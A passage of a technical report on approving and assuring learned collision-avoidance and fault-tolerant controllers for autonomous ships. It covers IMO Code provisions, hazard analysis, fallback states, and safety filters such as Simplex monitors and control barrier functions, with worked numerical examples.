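A proof like this covers one command at one moment. Proving that the ship will pass safely also requires a model of how it moves and an assumption about what the other ship will do. Krasowski and Althoff predict future positions by assuming that both vessels keep their course and speed, which is false if a ferry suddenly turns. They treat emergencies under a separate rule. A proof also doesn't cover errors in the network's inputs. If the radar misses the ferry, the network may give a command that would be correct only if the ferry weren't there.

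Müller and colleagues offer no proof about their policies. To guarantee compliance, they suggest a form of run-time enforcement that checks each action while the ship is under way. *Staying on Spec* (2026) uses temporal-logic rules for real-time monitoring and computes from data which positions the other vessel could reach.

### Hazards that nobody has written down

A search or a proof can only check a stated requirement, so neither can reveal one that everybody forgot. Hazard analysis is a way to look for these missing requirements. IMO's list of suitable methods includes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), whose handbook is available from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the European Maritime Safety Agency's Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT).

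STPA treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who controls what. On a ship with a learned collision-avoidance policy, a remote operator can override the policy, the policy sends a course to the autopilot, and the autopilot moves the rudder. The analysts then consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe. For a turn to starboard, they might find these:

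- The command never comes, because the tracker has lost the ferry.
- The command comes when it does harm, because there is a shoal to starboard.
- It comes too late, after the ferry has begun its own turn.
- It ends too soon, and the ship swings back towards its route before the ferry has passed.

Finally, they look for causes, including those that arise when every component works as designed. For a learned policy, these include the reward and the simulator. The fourth command might come from a reward that too heavily penalizes being off the route. They also look for reasons the operator's override could fail. For example, an operator may not take over because the screen still shows the policy in its normal mode.

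STPA does not produce a failure rate, and its results depend on what the analysts can imagine. But other methods can use those results. For example, the early return to the route can be written as a formula in signal temporal logic and then used as a target for falsification.

RBAT starts from the tasks that designers have assigned to software and people. For each task, analysts assess how bad a failure would be and which independent layers would prevent harm. If the policy fails to turn, for example, one layer could be a separate alarm that leaves an operator time to respond, and another could be an automatic stop, but the two are not independent if both depend on the same radar track.

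Analysts can therefore assess a network without knowing its failure rate, but counting layers does not show how often they will fail. The Code's chapter on risk assessment follows similar reasoning. Designers should remove hazards where they can and mitigate the rest, using independent layers in proportion to the risk. They should consider both single failures and foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, then test whether each mitigation works. An assessment may cover a single function, but it should include the effects on other functions.

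### Explaining a policy with a simpler model

An inspector cannot tell how a policy network will behave by reading its parameters, of which there may be tens of thousands or more. One remedy is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the policy. The developer records what the policy does in many situations and fits a decision tree to the records. One branch might say to turn right if a ship is within 2 kilometres and between 5 and 112 degrees to starboard. An officer can follow the tree and object to any branch that contradicts COLREG.

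The tree explains the policy only where the two agree, and a high overall agreement rate can hide frequent disagreement in one type of situation. Suppose the tree agrees with the policy in 9,700 of 10,000 situations, and 200 of the 10,000 involve a tug towing a barge. If half of the 300 disagreements involve tugs, the tree is wrong in 150 of those 200 situations. An inspector who relied on the 97 per cent agreement could conclude from the tree that the ship passes clear of tugs, when the policy would steer it across the towline.

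A surrogate can also match the policy's commands but misidentify their cause. If distance and closing speed usually change together, the tree may attribute a turn to distance when the policy responded to closing speed. Policies with memory are even harder to approximate. The network of Müller and colleagues has a memory layer, so its command can depend on what happened a minute earlier, and a tree that uses only current inputs cannot reproduce that dependence.

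Section 10.4 of the Code calls for software that is "transparent and explainable at all stages of its operational life", and extends this to every decision the software makes. On a strict reading, a surrogate that is wrong in 3 per cent of situations does not meet this standard, and it is hard to see how any large network would. The next sentence of the Code sets a milder aim of "an appropriate understanding" among relevant personnel, supported by auditable methods, data sources and design documents. A developer could meet this milder aim with a full record of the reward, the simulator and the tests, plus a surrogate whose errors are published by type of encounter. The Code leaves the choice between these readings to the national authority.

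### The five approval steps

IMO sets out an approval process in five steps. Suppose an owner wants to put a learned collision-avoidance policy on a small container ship.

1. *Preliminary design development.* The owner writes a concept of operations, which describes what the ship will do, where and with whose involvement. A first risk assessment identifies the critical functions. The owner also drafts the approval basis, the document against which the authority will later judge the ship.
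2. *Preliminary design approval.* The owner submits a full risk assessment, a summary of which tasks fall to people and which to software, and a list of departures from existing rules. A verification and validation plan explains how the owner will test the ship. It should consider wrong or unexpected inputs, the order and timing of inputs, and the response to faults.
3. *Testing.* IMO recommends simulations or model tests before full-scale trials. Once the individual systems have passed their tests and the authority has accepted any simulation results, a provisional certificate can let the ship start operating in a set area for a set period. The trial should have extra layers of protection, such as a different mode of operation from the final one.
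4. *Final approval.* The owner links each test result to the plan and shows that the ship meets the approval basis. The owner also proposes future inspections and states any limits on operation.
5. *Operation.* If a later change alters the concept of operations, the owner repeats the affected part of the risk assessment.

The steps may overlap, and the authority may accept a different process. Remote operators should help validate the system in realistic situations before it gets its certificates.

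According to the Code's guidance, simulation-based testing "should not replace full-scale testing". A learned policy needs simulation to test it in many encounters and sea trials to check the simulator. The Code gives no minimum number of encounters or pass rate, so two authorities could demand very different amounts of evidence for the same policy.

### Software principles without machine learning

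The Code's chapter on software contains general principles but no guidance for developers on applying them to a trained network, so the right-hand column below is one reasonable interpretation.

| Principle | What the Code expects | Possible evidence for a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality (10.1) | A well-defined ODD, and no use beyond the concept of operations | The conditions covered in training and testing |
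| Reliability (10.2) | Testing throughout the software's life | Repeated tests of every version, and failures recorded in service |
| Safety and security (10.3) | Measures against harm and outside interference | Hazard analysis, and protection of training data and network weights |
| Transparency and explainability (10.4) | Understandable decisions and auditable methods | Records of the reward and simulator, and a surrogate with its error rates |
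| Accountability (10.5) | Software traceable to those who develop, deploy or operate it | A record of who trained and approved each version |
| Robustness (10.6) | Consistent performance in varied circumstances | Tests with noise, faults and counterexamples |

No part of the Code, including this chapter, mentions machine learning, artificial intelligence or neural networks. This is consistent with the Code's neutrality about technology, under which a learned policy has to meet the same goals as a hand-written program. But the Code therefore has no provisions on choosing training encounters, checking a reward or validating a simulator, where a learned policy is most likely to go wrong. IMO may learn more from the operational data it plans to collect before making a code mandatory, which will happen in 2032 at the earliest, according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111*.

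### When the policy changes

Suppose after a year in service the policy turns the ship too late when it meets fast ferries, and the developer retrains it. The new network is the same size, takes the same inputs and runs on the same computer, but it may respond differently in any encounter.

Under section 5.2.2, a ship should have an additional survey after major modifications to systems related to autonomous functions. These modifications may include updates that could affect "the compatibility, security and stability of any software system". The retrained policy changes how the ship avoids collisions, which is a major modification in any ordinary sense, and the word "include" shows that the list is not complete. But the text is not explicit, and a developer could still argue, unconvincingly, that the policy affects none of the three listed properties because it connects to the same equipment,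 has the same protection against tampering and does not crash. It would be better for the authority to decide the question before issuing the first certificate.

Under other provisions, the owner should re-evaluate the concept of operations after any software change, and annual and intermediate surveys may include inspecting operational records. The ship should keep its data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. For a learned policy, this means saving the observations, the exact version of the network and, if the network has a memory, its internal state. Without this data, investigators could see that the ship turned late but could not rerun the decision.

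These provisions fit a policy that stays fixed between approved updates. A policy that kept learning at sea would no longer be the one the surveyor tested. Developers can still collect experience at sea, train a new version ashore and test it before release. A sensible test set would include old encounters, to catch skills the policy has lost, and new ones from a fresh search, because the old counterexamples targeted the previous version. If ten ships use the policy, one set of software tests can serve all ten, but each ship's surveyor and authority may need to see the results.

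### Class rules

A classification society writes technical rules for ships and inspects ships against them. Under the Code, a national authority can let such a society issue the certificate for an autonomous ship, so these societies' rules may fill some of the gaps IMO left.

DNV's AROS class notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships cover navigation, engineering, operational and safety functions separately. For each function, the notation shows the degree of autonomy, from decision support to full autonomy, and whether control is on board or elsewhere. ABS, the American classification society, has separate notations for autonomous and remote-control functions and sets its requirements according to the risk. Both approaches suit a ship on which software keeps the navigational watch while engineers remain aboard. However, the notations describe what a function does and who supervises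 it, not whether it contains a trained network.

Under DNV's recommended practice on the assurance of AI-enabled systems, developers make explicit claims about a system and support each with arguments and evidence. For a container ship's control policy, one claim might be that it gives way correctly in fog, supported by simulated encounters, sea trials and a check of the simulator against the trials. This approach suits learned controllers better than a checklist written for conventional software does. However, a recommended practice is binding only when a contract, a class rule or an authority requires it.

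The societies also share a requirement for computer-based systems, UR E22, which the Code cites. UR E22 sorts systems into three categories by the consequences of failure and includes rules for managing software changes. A collision-avoidance policy that steers the ship would presumably belong in the highest category, because its failure could immediately endanger people. The developer would then have to document and test a retrained version even if its interfaces had not changed.

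## Fault tolerance after equipment breaks

A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, and a failure is the loss of a required function. A worn shaft bearing is a fault. If the shaft then seizes and the propeller stops, propulsion on that side has failed. Fault tolerance is the ability to keep performing a required function despite faults. It always refers to a particular function, since a ship with one stopped propeller may still be able to cross a fjord but not to berth.

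People use "fault tolerance" for two different problems. If the controller fails, something else has to take over, such as a simpler controller or a remote operator. If other equipment on the ship fails, the controller has to steer with whatever still works. This is difficult for a learned controller because it learned its policy on a ship that handled differently.

### One propeller fewer

Suppose a container ship has two stern propellers, each 3 metres from the centreline, and a bow thruster 30 metres forward of the point about which the ship turns. Let P and S be the thrust of the port and starboard propellers, and B the bow thruster's push to starboard, all in kilonewtons. Leaving the rudders aside for now, the three machines produce

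forward thrust = P + S

sideways push = B

turning moment = 3P − 3S + 30B

where a positive moment swings the bow to starboard. To go straight ahead with 100 kilonewtons, the allocation layer sets P and S to 50 and B to zero.

Suppose the port propeller fails and the starboard propeller supplies all 100 kilonewtons. This turns the bow to port with a moment of 300 kilonewton-metres. The bow thruster can cancel that moment by pushing with 10 kilonewtons, because it acts at a distance of 30 metres. But this leaves a sideways push of 10 kilonewtons, with no machine left to cancel it. The controller could set forward thrust, sideways push and turning moment independently when all three machines worked, but now it can set any two of them, and those determine the third.

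In open water the sideways push hardly matters, because the ship can point slightly to port of its track to make up for the drift. Beside a quay it may matter a great deal. Slowing down reduces the push in proportion to the thrust, so at 50 kilonewtons of thrust it is 5 kilonewtons. Removing the push requires another machine, such as a rudder 30 metres behind the turning point. If the rudder pushed the stern to port with 5 kilonewtons, the bow thruster could drop to 5 kilonewtons as well. Their moments would add up to 300 kilonewton-metres, and their sideways pushes would cancel.

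A ship's control authority is the range of forces and moments it can produce. When equipment breaks, software can make good use of the remaining authority, but it cannot restore what was lost.

The allocation layer also has to know which propeller has failed. The table shows what happens when it does not.

| Condition of the ship | What the allocation layer assumes | Orders (P, S, B) | Actual thrust | Actual sideways push | Actual turning moment |
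|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Both propellers work | 50, 50, 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Port propeller dead | Both propellers work | 50, 50, 0 | 50 | 0 | 150 to port |
| Port propeller dead | Port propeller dead | 0, 100, 10 | 100 | 10 to starboard | 0 |
| Port propeller dead | Starboard propeller dead | 100, 0, −10 | 0 | 10 to port | 300 to port |

Ordinary feedback does not correct the ship's course in the second row. The course controller measures a swing to port and commands a turning moment of 150 kilonewton-metres to starboard. The allocation layer, which still treats the port propeller as working, raises that propeller's order to 75 and cuts the starboard one to 25. This halves the ship's thrust, and the ship keeps turning to port. The wrong diagnosis in the last row is worse because it shuts down the working propeller.

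### Withstanding a fault or diagnosing it

*Fault Tolerant Control for Autonomous Surface Vehicles via Model Reference Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) divides fault-tolerant control into passive and active methods. A passive controller is fixed, and its designers make it robust enough to withstand every fault they expect. For example, it might hold a roughly straight course whichever propeller stops. It doesn't need to diagnose the fault, but this robustness makes the ship perform less well when nothing is broken. Zhang and colleagues consider the method suitable only for small faults.

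An active controller detects a fault, locates it and then reconfigures itself, as in the third row of the table. It can perform well before and after the fault, but it depends on a correct diagnosis, and the ship has to survive until that diagnosis is made.

Panetsos and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis for Underwater Vehicles using Moving Horizon Estimation and Gaussian Processes*, tested such a diagnosis on an underwater robot with seven thrusters, in a tank about 6 metres long. Their program compares the robot's motion with a mathematical model to calculate how much force is missing. It then compares three seconds of data with the shortfall that each thruster's failure would cause, picks the best match and estimates how much thrust that thruster has lost. On the container ship, a port propeller that failed under an order of 50 would leave a shortfall of 50 in thrust and 150 in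 moment to starboard. A failed starboard propeller would leave the same shortfall in thrust and the opposite one in moment.

In the first test, the program found a dead thruster in about 2 seconds. In later tests, the robot followed an oval path while one thruster lost half, three quarters or all of its thrust, and the program identified the fault each time. The healthy thrusters' scores also rose, because the four horizontal thrusters push in similar ways and their signatures partly overlap.

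No model is exact, so some force always seems to be missing. Panetsos and Kyriakopoulos trained a statistical model on more than 100,000 samples of fault-free operation to predict this error and subtract it. Without that correction, several thrusters set off false alarms before anything had broken. The scores for these false alarms were about as high as the score for the real fault, so raising the alarm threshold would not have fixed this. This is good evidence that learning can help where a model falls short, although here it only corrects the model, and a conventional controller still does the steering.

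The tank had almost no waves or current, and the method assumes one fault at a time. If weed fouled both of the container ship's propellers and each lost half its thrust, the ship would slow without turning, which matches neither propeller's signature. A signature also grows with the force ordered, so an idle thruster has none. Unless the ship tested its bow thruster on the way, a failed one could go unnoticed across an ocean until the ship reached the harbour entrance.

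### The Delft design of 2021

Zhang and colleagues, who worked at Sun Yat-sen University and Delft University of Technology, built a learned controller into an active scheme. The order to the ship is the sum of two parts:

order = baseline command + learned correction

A PID controller designed for a simplified model of the ship provides the baseline command. The model also runs alongside the real ship as a reference, and a network trained with SAC corrects the baseline command to make the ship move as the model does. Because the baseline controller works from the start, training does not have to begin with random steering.

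The third component is a fault observer, which compares the measured speeds and rate of turn with the reference model's. If the model predicts a turn of 1 degree per second and the gyro keeps reading 1.5, the observer's output settles near 0.5. The network receives this output along with the baseline command and the differences between the ship's measured state and the model's.

The researchers tested one kind of fault, a constant error (bias) in the gyro that measures the rate of turn. Even a small bias can hold a ship off its heading. Suppose the gyro in the earlier autopilot, with gains of 0.5 and 8 seconds, reads half a degree per second too far to starboard. While the ship is going straight, the autopilot applies 4 degrees of port rudder to correct a turn that isn't happening. The ship then turns to port and settles 8 degrees off its course, where the 4 degrees of starboard rudder that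 the autopilot applies for the heading error cancel the 4 degrees of port rudder.

Training consisted of 1,500 runs of 100 seconds each, or about 42 hours of sailing, with a simulated model supply ship. With the gyro fault, the full design followed the planned track much more closely than the baseline controller alone. Zhang and colleagues present these results as graphs and give no summary figures.

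The comparison does not show which component produced the improvement, because the study did not test a conventional PID controller with the observer's fault estimate subtracted from the gyro reading. The study claims stable tracking, but its proof covers only the error in the fault estimate and assumes that the learned correction fully compensates for whatever the simplified model leaves out. If the correction falls short, the observer's fault estimate will include part of the modelling error, and the network will receive that wrong estimate.

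Researchers still combine the two ideas. *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026) applies them to drones.

### Recovery without a diagnosis

Sometimes a vehicle detects abnormal behaviour but its fault management system cannot identify the cause. Lagattu, Le Chenadec and colleagues (2024) call such faults non-diagnosable. In *DRL-Based Thruster Fault Recovery for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, they trained a controller to handle these faults and compared it with a standard PID controller in simulation. They report that the learned controller coped with partial and total thruster faults that would otherwise have prevented the underwater vehicle from completing its mission.

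Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026), in *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, examined what makes this kind of training work. They simulated a floating platform with eight thrusters and a reaction wheel, a spinning disc that turns the platform. It starts up to 3 metres from its goal and has to stay within 5 centimetres of it for 50 consecutive steps. In each run, up to four thrusters are faulty, according to the formula

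actual thrust = s × ordered thrust + d

A partly blocked thruster has s between 0 and 1, and a dead one has s equal to 0. A thruster jammed open has a positive d and pushes even when the order is zero.

The policy observes only the platform's position, direction and motion. It is trained with PPO, which uses a value network to predict future reward. During training, the value network also receives the true condition of every thruster. The deployed controller does not need this information because it runs only the policy.

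For example, suppose a starting position is worth 80 with healthy thrusters and 40 with two dead ones. A value network that cannot distinguish the two cases predicts 60 for both. If the policy handles the dead thrusters unusually well and earns 50, its advantage is −10, and PPO discourages behaviour it should encourage. A value network that receives the thruster status as input predicts 40, so the advantage is +10.

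The table gives the results with four faulty thrusters.

| Policy | Where the true thruster condition was available | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without faults | Nowhere | 4.8% |
| With memory, trained on random faults (best of four) | Nowhere | 4.0% |
| Without memory, trained on random faults | Value network, in training only | 66.4% |
| With memory, trained on random faults | Value network, in training only | 70.2% |
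| Fully informed | Policy, in training and in use | 82.4% |

Each result comes from 5,120 runs per trained policy and three repetitions of the training, so the large gaps are not due to chance. The best comparison is between the policies at 4.0 and 70.2 per cent, because they had the same kind of memory and faced the same faults. Training a ship's controller therefore requires both random faults in the simulator and an algorithm that can judge each action against what was possible with the equipment that still worked.

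When the faults occurred mid-run, success fell by about five percentage points, whether or not the policy had memory. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez call this adaptation, but a policy without memory cannot use past movements to identify which thruster has failed. It applies one rule that happens to work under many faults, which older terminology calls passive tolerance. Such a rule can handle four large faults at once, which is evidence against the view that passive methods suit only small faults.

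The platform had more thrusters than it needed, with eight thrusters and a wheel to control three movements, while the container ship has three machines for three movements. Even so, losing four thrusters cut the platform's success rate to 52.2 per cent, and to 80.1 per cent for the fully informed policy. Some of the fully informed policy's failures are probably due to lost control authority, although that policy was also trained and may not be the best possible. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez ran the whole study in two-dimensional simulation and did not test the transfer to real hardware.

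Such transfers have succeeded on an easier task. In *Cross-platform Learning-based Fault Tolerant Surfacing Controller for Underwater Robots*, Hamamatsu, Remmas and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that brings a damaged robot to the surface with its remaining actuators, without identifying which ones have failed. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez cite a real-world success rate of 85.7 per cent for it. But surfacing a robot requires much less control authority than berthing a ship.

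### A reactor loop after its pump is lost

The strongest claim for learned fault response is that it works in situations where models fail. *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor* (Montana, Jacobs and colleagues, presented at a conference in 2026) makes this claim for a submarine's reactor. If the reactor loses a coolant pump, the safety system may shut it down by dropping the control rods. This protects the reactor but can leave the submarine short of power.

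The alternative is natural circulation, in which hot water rises and cooled water sinks, keeping the loop flowing without a pump. The flow is weak and depends on the submarine's angle, so the reactor can produce only limited power. Montana and colleagues argue that conventional control is hard to apply here because the equations for normal operation no longer hold.

The simulation used a simplified loop with two legs. Each leg has a heat exchanger that removes heat and four heaters that stand in for the reactor. The policy receives the tilt angle and each leg's current temperature and two previous readings, then decides which of the eight heaters to switch on. At each step, it earns one point per heater, minus a fixed penalty if the temperature is above the limit. Training used PPO with random starting temperatures and angles.

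In the simulation, the policy brought or kept the temperature under the limit from both cold and overheated starts. In one run, the researchers tilted the loop by 35 degrees, and the policy switched off some heaters as one leg grew hotter. When they then reduced a heat exchanger's cooling capacity, the policy switched off more heaters.

The training described in the study varies only the temperature and the angle, so the heat-exchanger fault was apparently new to the policy. It also came on top of the lost pump. The policy probably coped because the symptom was familiar. The right response to overheated water is less heating, whatever the cause. An unfamiliar fault is less dangerous when the right response is familiar, but the right response can depend on which part failed, as when losing the port propeller requires the opposite correction to losing the starboard one.

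To test sensitivity to model error, the researchers gave the policy wrong temperatures. They trained one version with 1-kelvin errors, chosen at each step to make the policy as uncertain as possible about what to do. After an initial swing, this version kept the water below the limit with 4-kelvin errors. Larger errors pushed the temperature over the limit, though performance declined more slowly than for a policy trained without errors.

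A wrong reading is only one kind of model error. Water in a real loop might flow more slowly than in the simulator, so switching off a heater would take effect later than it did there. The study did not vary the flow or the delay.

It did not compare the policy with a conventional controller either. An engineer could write a rule that switches heaters off in steps as the hotter leg approaches the limit, starting 4 kelvins early to allow for bad readings. That rule might produce less power than the policy or do just as well. Montana and colleagues acknowledge that learned controllers can be inferior where a model describes the system adequately, but without a comparison their results cannot show that learning is better for this system.

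The policy also learned from a model, the simulator, and Montana and colleagues name the need for an accurate simulator as the main difficulty of their method. At best, therefore, the claim holds in a narrower form, that learning may help when engineers can simulate a fault but cannot easily design a controller for it. If nobody knows how the damaged ship will behave, the simulator will be wrong as well.

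A decision tree fitted to the policy showed that the policy switches on all the heaters when one leg is much hotter than the other. Montana and colleagues consider this arguably harmless, because the physics of the loop prevents such large differences. But a broken sensor could report one. If it read far too low on one leg while the other leg was near its limit, the policy might switch on all the heaters.

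### Faults missing from the simulator

Training covers only the faults that someone thought to simulate. Engineers usually address this by randomising those faults, which is a good solution for combinations. With eight thrusters and three types of fault, there are 24 single faults but 7,458 ways for one to four thrusters to be faulty at once, even before counting severity. Random training can sample all of these, whereas engineers could not design a controller for each.

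Randomisation is less effective against types of fault that the formula leaves out. On the floating platform, every fault scaled a thruster's output or added a constant push. A rope around a propeller also drags on the hull, and a worn control valve may deliver the right thrust several seconds late. A policy might cope with these faults, but its record with dead and jammed thrusters is little evidence that it will. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, one aircraft study with more encouraging results, reports that a controller trained entirely in advance withstood six failures it had not been prepared for.

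Another approach is to leave direct control to established methods. *Unknown fault tolerant control using deep reinforcement learning* proposes a learned high-level controller that blends the commands of several conventional ones, such as PID controllers. Engineers can inspect each conventional controller separately, but blending sound commands can produce an unsound one. For example, if one controller steers to port to avoid an obstacle and another steers to starboard, an equal blend of their commands would keep the ship heading straight at the obstacle.

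A wrong diagnosis does the most harm to a policy that relies on one. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy that receives six numbers describing which control surfaces are stuck and at what angle. The paper assumes that these numbers are available in flight, for instance from sensors that compare each surface's position with its commanded position. Developers of such a policy should also test it with wrong numbers, because mixing up left and right could have the same result for an aircraft as the last row of the table shows for the container ship.

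Online adaptation can help a controller handle unanticipated faults by letting it learn how the vehicle behaves after one occurs. In *An integrated interpretable control effectiveness learning and nonlinear control allocation methodology* (2026), an aircraft's rudder sticks at a fixed angle. When the allocation program's predictions drift from the measured motion, the program updates its model and shifts the work to the healthy surfaces. After a short disturbance, the aircraft follows its commands again. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, a Delft thesis, adds online adaptive control because agents trained only in advance often cannot adapt in service.

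Controllers take time to adapt to a fault. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, the elevator of an F-16 fighter lost half its effectiveness in a simplified simulation, and the controller needed up to 15 seconds to adapt. A ship at 10 knots covers 77 metres in 15 seconds. Ships also respond to their controls much more slowly than fighters, so a ship's controller would probably need longer to gather the same information. Some faults cannot be identified from ordinary motion, so the controller has to make deliberate test movements. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez suspect that a thruster jammed open is one such fault. A ship can make these movements in open water but not beside a quay.

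A controller that adapts in service is also harder to approve, and how much harder depends on what it can change. Testers can explore in advance the limited behaviour of an allocation program that adjusts one number per thruster, from 0 (dead) to 1 (healthy), but not that of a network that changes all its parameters at sea.

A policy that copes with faults without diagnosing them can also hide the damage, which is a problem on a ship with few people. The container ship might reach its next waypoint on time with a failing propeller, giving the shore crew no reason to check for damage. The ship would then have no spare control authority when the next fault occurred. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez trained a version that produces a human-readable estimate of each thruster's condition, but its success rate with four faults was 11 percentage points lower.

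That drawback arose in a design that also feeds the estimate into the policy. A separate diagnosis program like that of Panetsos and Kyriakopoulos would not have to feed its estimate into the policy. The policy could hold the ship steady in the first seconds after a fault while the other program identified what had broken and reported it ashore. False alarms would take up some of the operators' attention but would not change the steering. If the report was correct, the operators could order a tug before the ship reached a berth with 10 kilonewtons of sideways push that it could not cancel.

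## Fail-safe behaviour and fallback states

A fail-safe system stops harmlessly when part of it breaks. When a lift loses power, for example, springs close its brakes. A fail-operational system keeps working well enough to reach a point where it can stop safely. An airliner landing automatically in fog needs such a system because it cannot stop in the air.

Most ships need both fail-safe and fail-operational systems. A bow thruster in open water can fail safely by dropping to zero thrust, but the steering in a narrow channel has to keep working after a fault. Under the Code, all systems for autonomous operation should include "fail-safe mechanisms and emergency protocols". However, IMO does not define "fail-safe", and the term is hard to define for a ship because no single state is always safe.

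### Three ships that should not simply stop

Suppose a container ship blacks out and its propellers stop 1,800 metres upwind of some rocks. The wind pushes it towards them at half a metre per second, so it has an hour to restart a generator or drop anchor. The anchor helps only if the water is shallow enough and the seabed holds it.

If a ship loses its link to the remote operations centre in a traffic separation scheme (a pair of one-way lanes in busy waters) but its engines, radar and navigation system still work, it would usually do better to continue along the lane, avoid collisions by itself and stop after leaving the scheme. Stopping in the lane would force every ship behind it to go round, and COLREG requires ships to avoid anchoring in such a scheme as far as practicable. The ship can continue only if its navigation system works without the link. Under the Code, an autonomous ship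 has no privilege over conventional ships, so it cannot expect others to make room because it has lost its link.

In the last case, a ship is crossing ahead of a loaded tanker at 5 metres per second when its collision-avoidance computer crashes. The tanker's track lies 250 metres ahead, and the tanker is 3,000 metres from the crossing point, moving at 7.5 metres per second. If the ship keeps its course and speed, it will be 1,750 metres beyond the track when the tanker arrives. If an emergency routine brakes at 0.05 metres per second squared, the ship stops after 100 seconds and 250 metres, on the tanker's track. The tanker is then 300 seconds away, and a large loaded tanker usually cannot stop in that time.

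A routine that only stopped the ship would do nothing for the ship near the rocks, and it would endanger the other two.

### From degraded state to contingency plan

Under IMO's approach, a ship with one system outside its operational design domain is in a degraded state and may continue. Once the whole ship leaves its operational envelope, it should enter a predefined fallback state. The fallback response covers entering that state, staying in it safely and eventually recovering. If the ship goes outside its fallback states, a contingency plan begins.

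This sequence is meant to keep the ship out of an unsafe state. A ship is in an unsafe state mainly when it operates outside the OE "but not within a fallback state", but also when it operates beyond its capabilities in a way that could directly cause an accident.

The Code's section on redundancy equates "a reduced performance level" with a fallback state, but under chapter 8, reduced performance within the OE would normally count as a degraded state. Chapter 8 is the better guide because it matches the definitions.

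The blackout shows how the sequence works. Let the ship have two generators and an OE that allows it to sail on one.

- **02:00, degraded state.** One generator trips and the other carries the load. The ship alerts its operators, since loss of redundancy is one of the Code's examples of a reason for an alert.
- **02:20, drifting as a fallback state.** The other generator trips. The ship loses propulsion and leaves its OE, 1,800 metres from the rocks. Batteries run the radios, lights and controls while the machinery system tries to restart a generator.
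- **02:50, anchoring as a fallback state.** No generator has started, and the ship is now 900 metres from the rocks. It drops its anchor without help from anyone aboard, which the Code expects its anchoring equipment to be able to do.
- **03:00, contingency plan.** The anchor drags. The operators warn the coastguard and nearby ships and call a tug, which can use the ship's emergency towing gear.

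The last step may come too late if the nearest tug needs two hours, so the operators should call the tug at 02:00, when the ship has lost only its spare generator. The owner could also plan a route that leaves the tug enough time to arrive. At this drift speed, a ship that stays at least 3,600 metres upwind of any rocks has at least two hours before it reaches them.

Under the Code, a fallback state should prevent the ship's condition from getting worse. Drifting does this only when there is enough open water downwind, so the conditions for entering this state should include position, wind and depth.

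The provisions for a lost connection depend on its cause. After an ordinary loss, the ship should enter a fallback state "when necessary", so a ship whose OE allows for an hour without contact can continue for that long. After a security incident, it should enter one whenever communication is lost. The ship's systems may be unable to distinguish a broken antenna from an attack, so a cautious owner would plan for both.

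### Layers that do not fail together

The record attached to a ship's certificate lists each fallback state, the conditions for entering it and the response. If there are several, it also gives the order in which the ship tries them. The responses should be testable, and the owner's verification plan should cover them. For the blackout, a convincing test would be to cut the power on a real ship in open water and check whether the anchor drops.

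Fallback states count as layers of protection, and IMO wants those layers to be mainly independent. Depending on the risk assessment, more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time in normal operation. Restarting a generator and dropping the anchor are not independent if both need the same battery. The anchor is also no use in water 300 metres deep.

Under Section 16.3.2, the ship should also be able to operate safely "by alternative means" if the autonomous navigation system fails. The Code does not specify the means. A second computer running the same network would repeat the first one's mistakes. A remote operator could take over, but not if the link is lost. The remaining option is a different controller aboard the ship, which designers can combine with a learned policy in several ways.

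### Switching to a trusted backup

The simplest design, which control engineers call a Simplex architecture, pairs a learned controller with a simpler backup that engineers can check thoroughly. A monitor lets the learned controller steer as long as the backup could still bring the ship back to safety.

Suppose a ship is approaching a shoal at 5 metres per second and has to stop before a safety line 300 metres ahead. It can brake at 0.05 metres per second squared, and each command lasts ten seconds. The learned policy's next command is to accelerate at 0.02 metres per second squared. After ten seconds the ship would have covered 51 metres and reached 5.2 metres per second, and it would need another 270 metres to stop. Because the total of 321 metres would take the ship past the safety line, the monitor switches control to the backup, which brakes fully and stops the ship after 250 metres.

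This design is attractive because an authority needs to trust only the monitor and the backup, not the learned policy. However, a cautious monitor may keep the backup in control for most of a passage through a busy port, so the ship gains little from the learned policy. Control may also switch repeatedly between the learned policy and the backup. A backup that can only brake would still stop the ship in front of the tanker.

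### Finding the closest safe command

A predictive safety filter changes the learned command as little as possible. Vaaler, Husa and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation*, built one for path following and collision avoidance. At every step, the filter plans N commands, u₀ to u_(N−1), by solving this problem:

minimise ‖u₀ − u_L‖²

subject to

- x₀ = the ship's present state
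- x_(i+1) = f(x_i, u_i), the ship model
- every state x_i is safe, and every command u_i is within the machinery's limits
- the last state, x_N, is in the terminal safe set

Here u_L is the learned command. The double bars denote the size of the change, weighted to penalise some changes more than others. The ship carries out only u₀, and the filter then solves the problem again. Model predictive control solves a similar problem but follows a planned route instead of the learned command.

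Without the last condition, a plan could look safe because it ended just before the ship hit something. The terminal safe set contains the states from which a known, simple controller could keep the ship safe indefinitely, so every plan ends in a state where that controller can take over as a backup.

In the shoal example, with a plan of one ten-second step, the filter selects zero acceleration, the value closest to 0.02 that still leaves room to stop. The ship covers 50 metres at constant speed and can then stop in the remaining 250. At the next step, only full braking satisfies the conditions, so the filter applies it whatever the policy proposes.

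A control barrier function reaches a decision without planning a path. It is a number, h, that stays at or above zero as long as the ship is safe. For the shoal, h can be the distance to the safety line minus the stopping distance, or 300 − 250 = 50 metres. The filter accepts a command only if

rate of change of h + k × h ≥ 0

so h may fall quickly while it is large but only slowly as it nears zero. With k at 0.05 per second, h may fall by at most 2.5 metres per second. At constant speed it would fall by 5, so the ship has to brake at 0.025 metres per second squared, which shortens its stopping distance by 2.5 metres every second.

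| Design | Acceleration in the shoal example (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | +0.02 |
| Predictive safety filter | 0 |
| Control barrier function, k = 0.05 | −0.025 |
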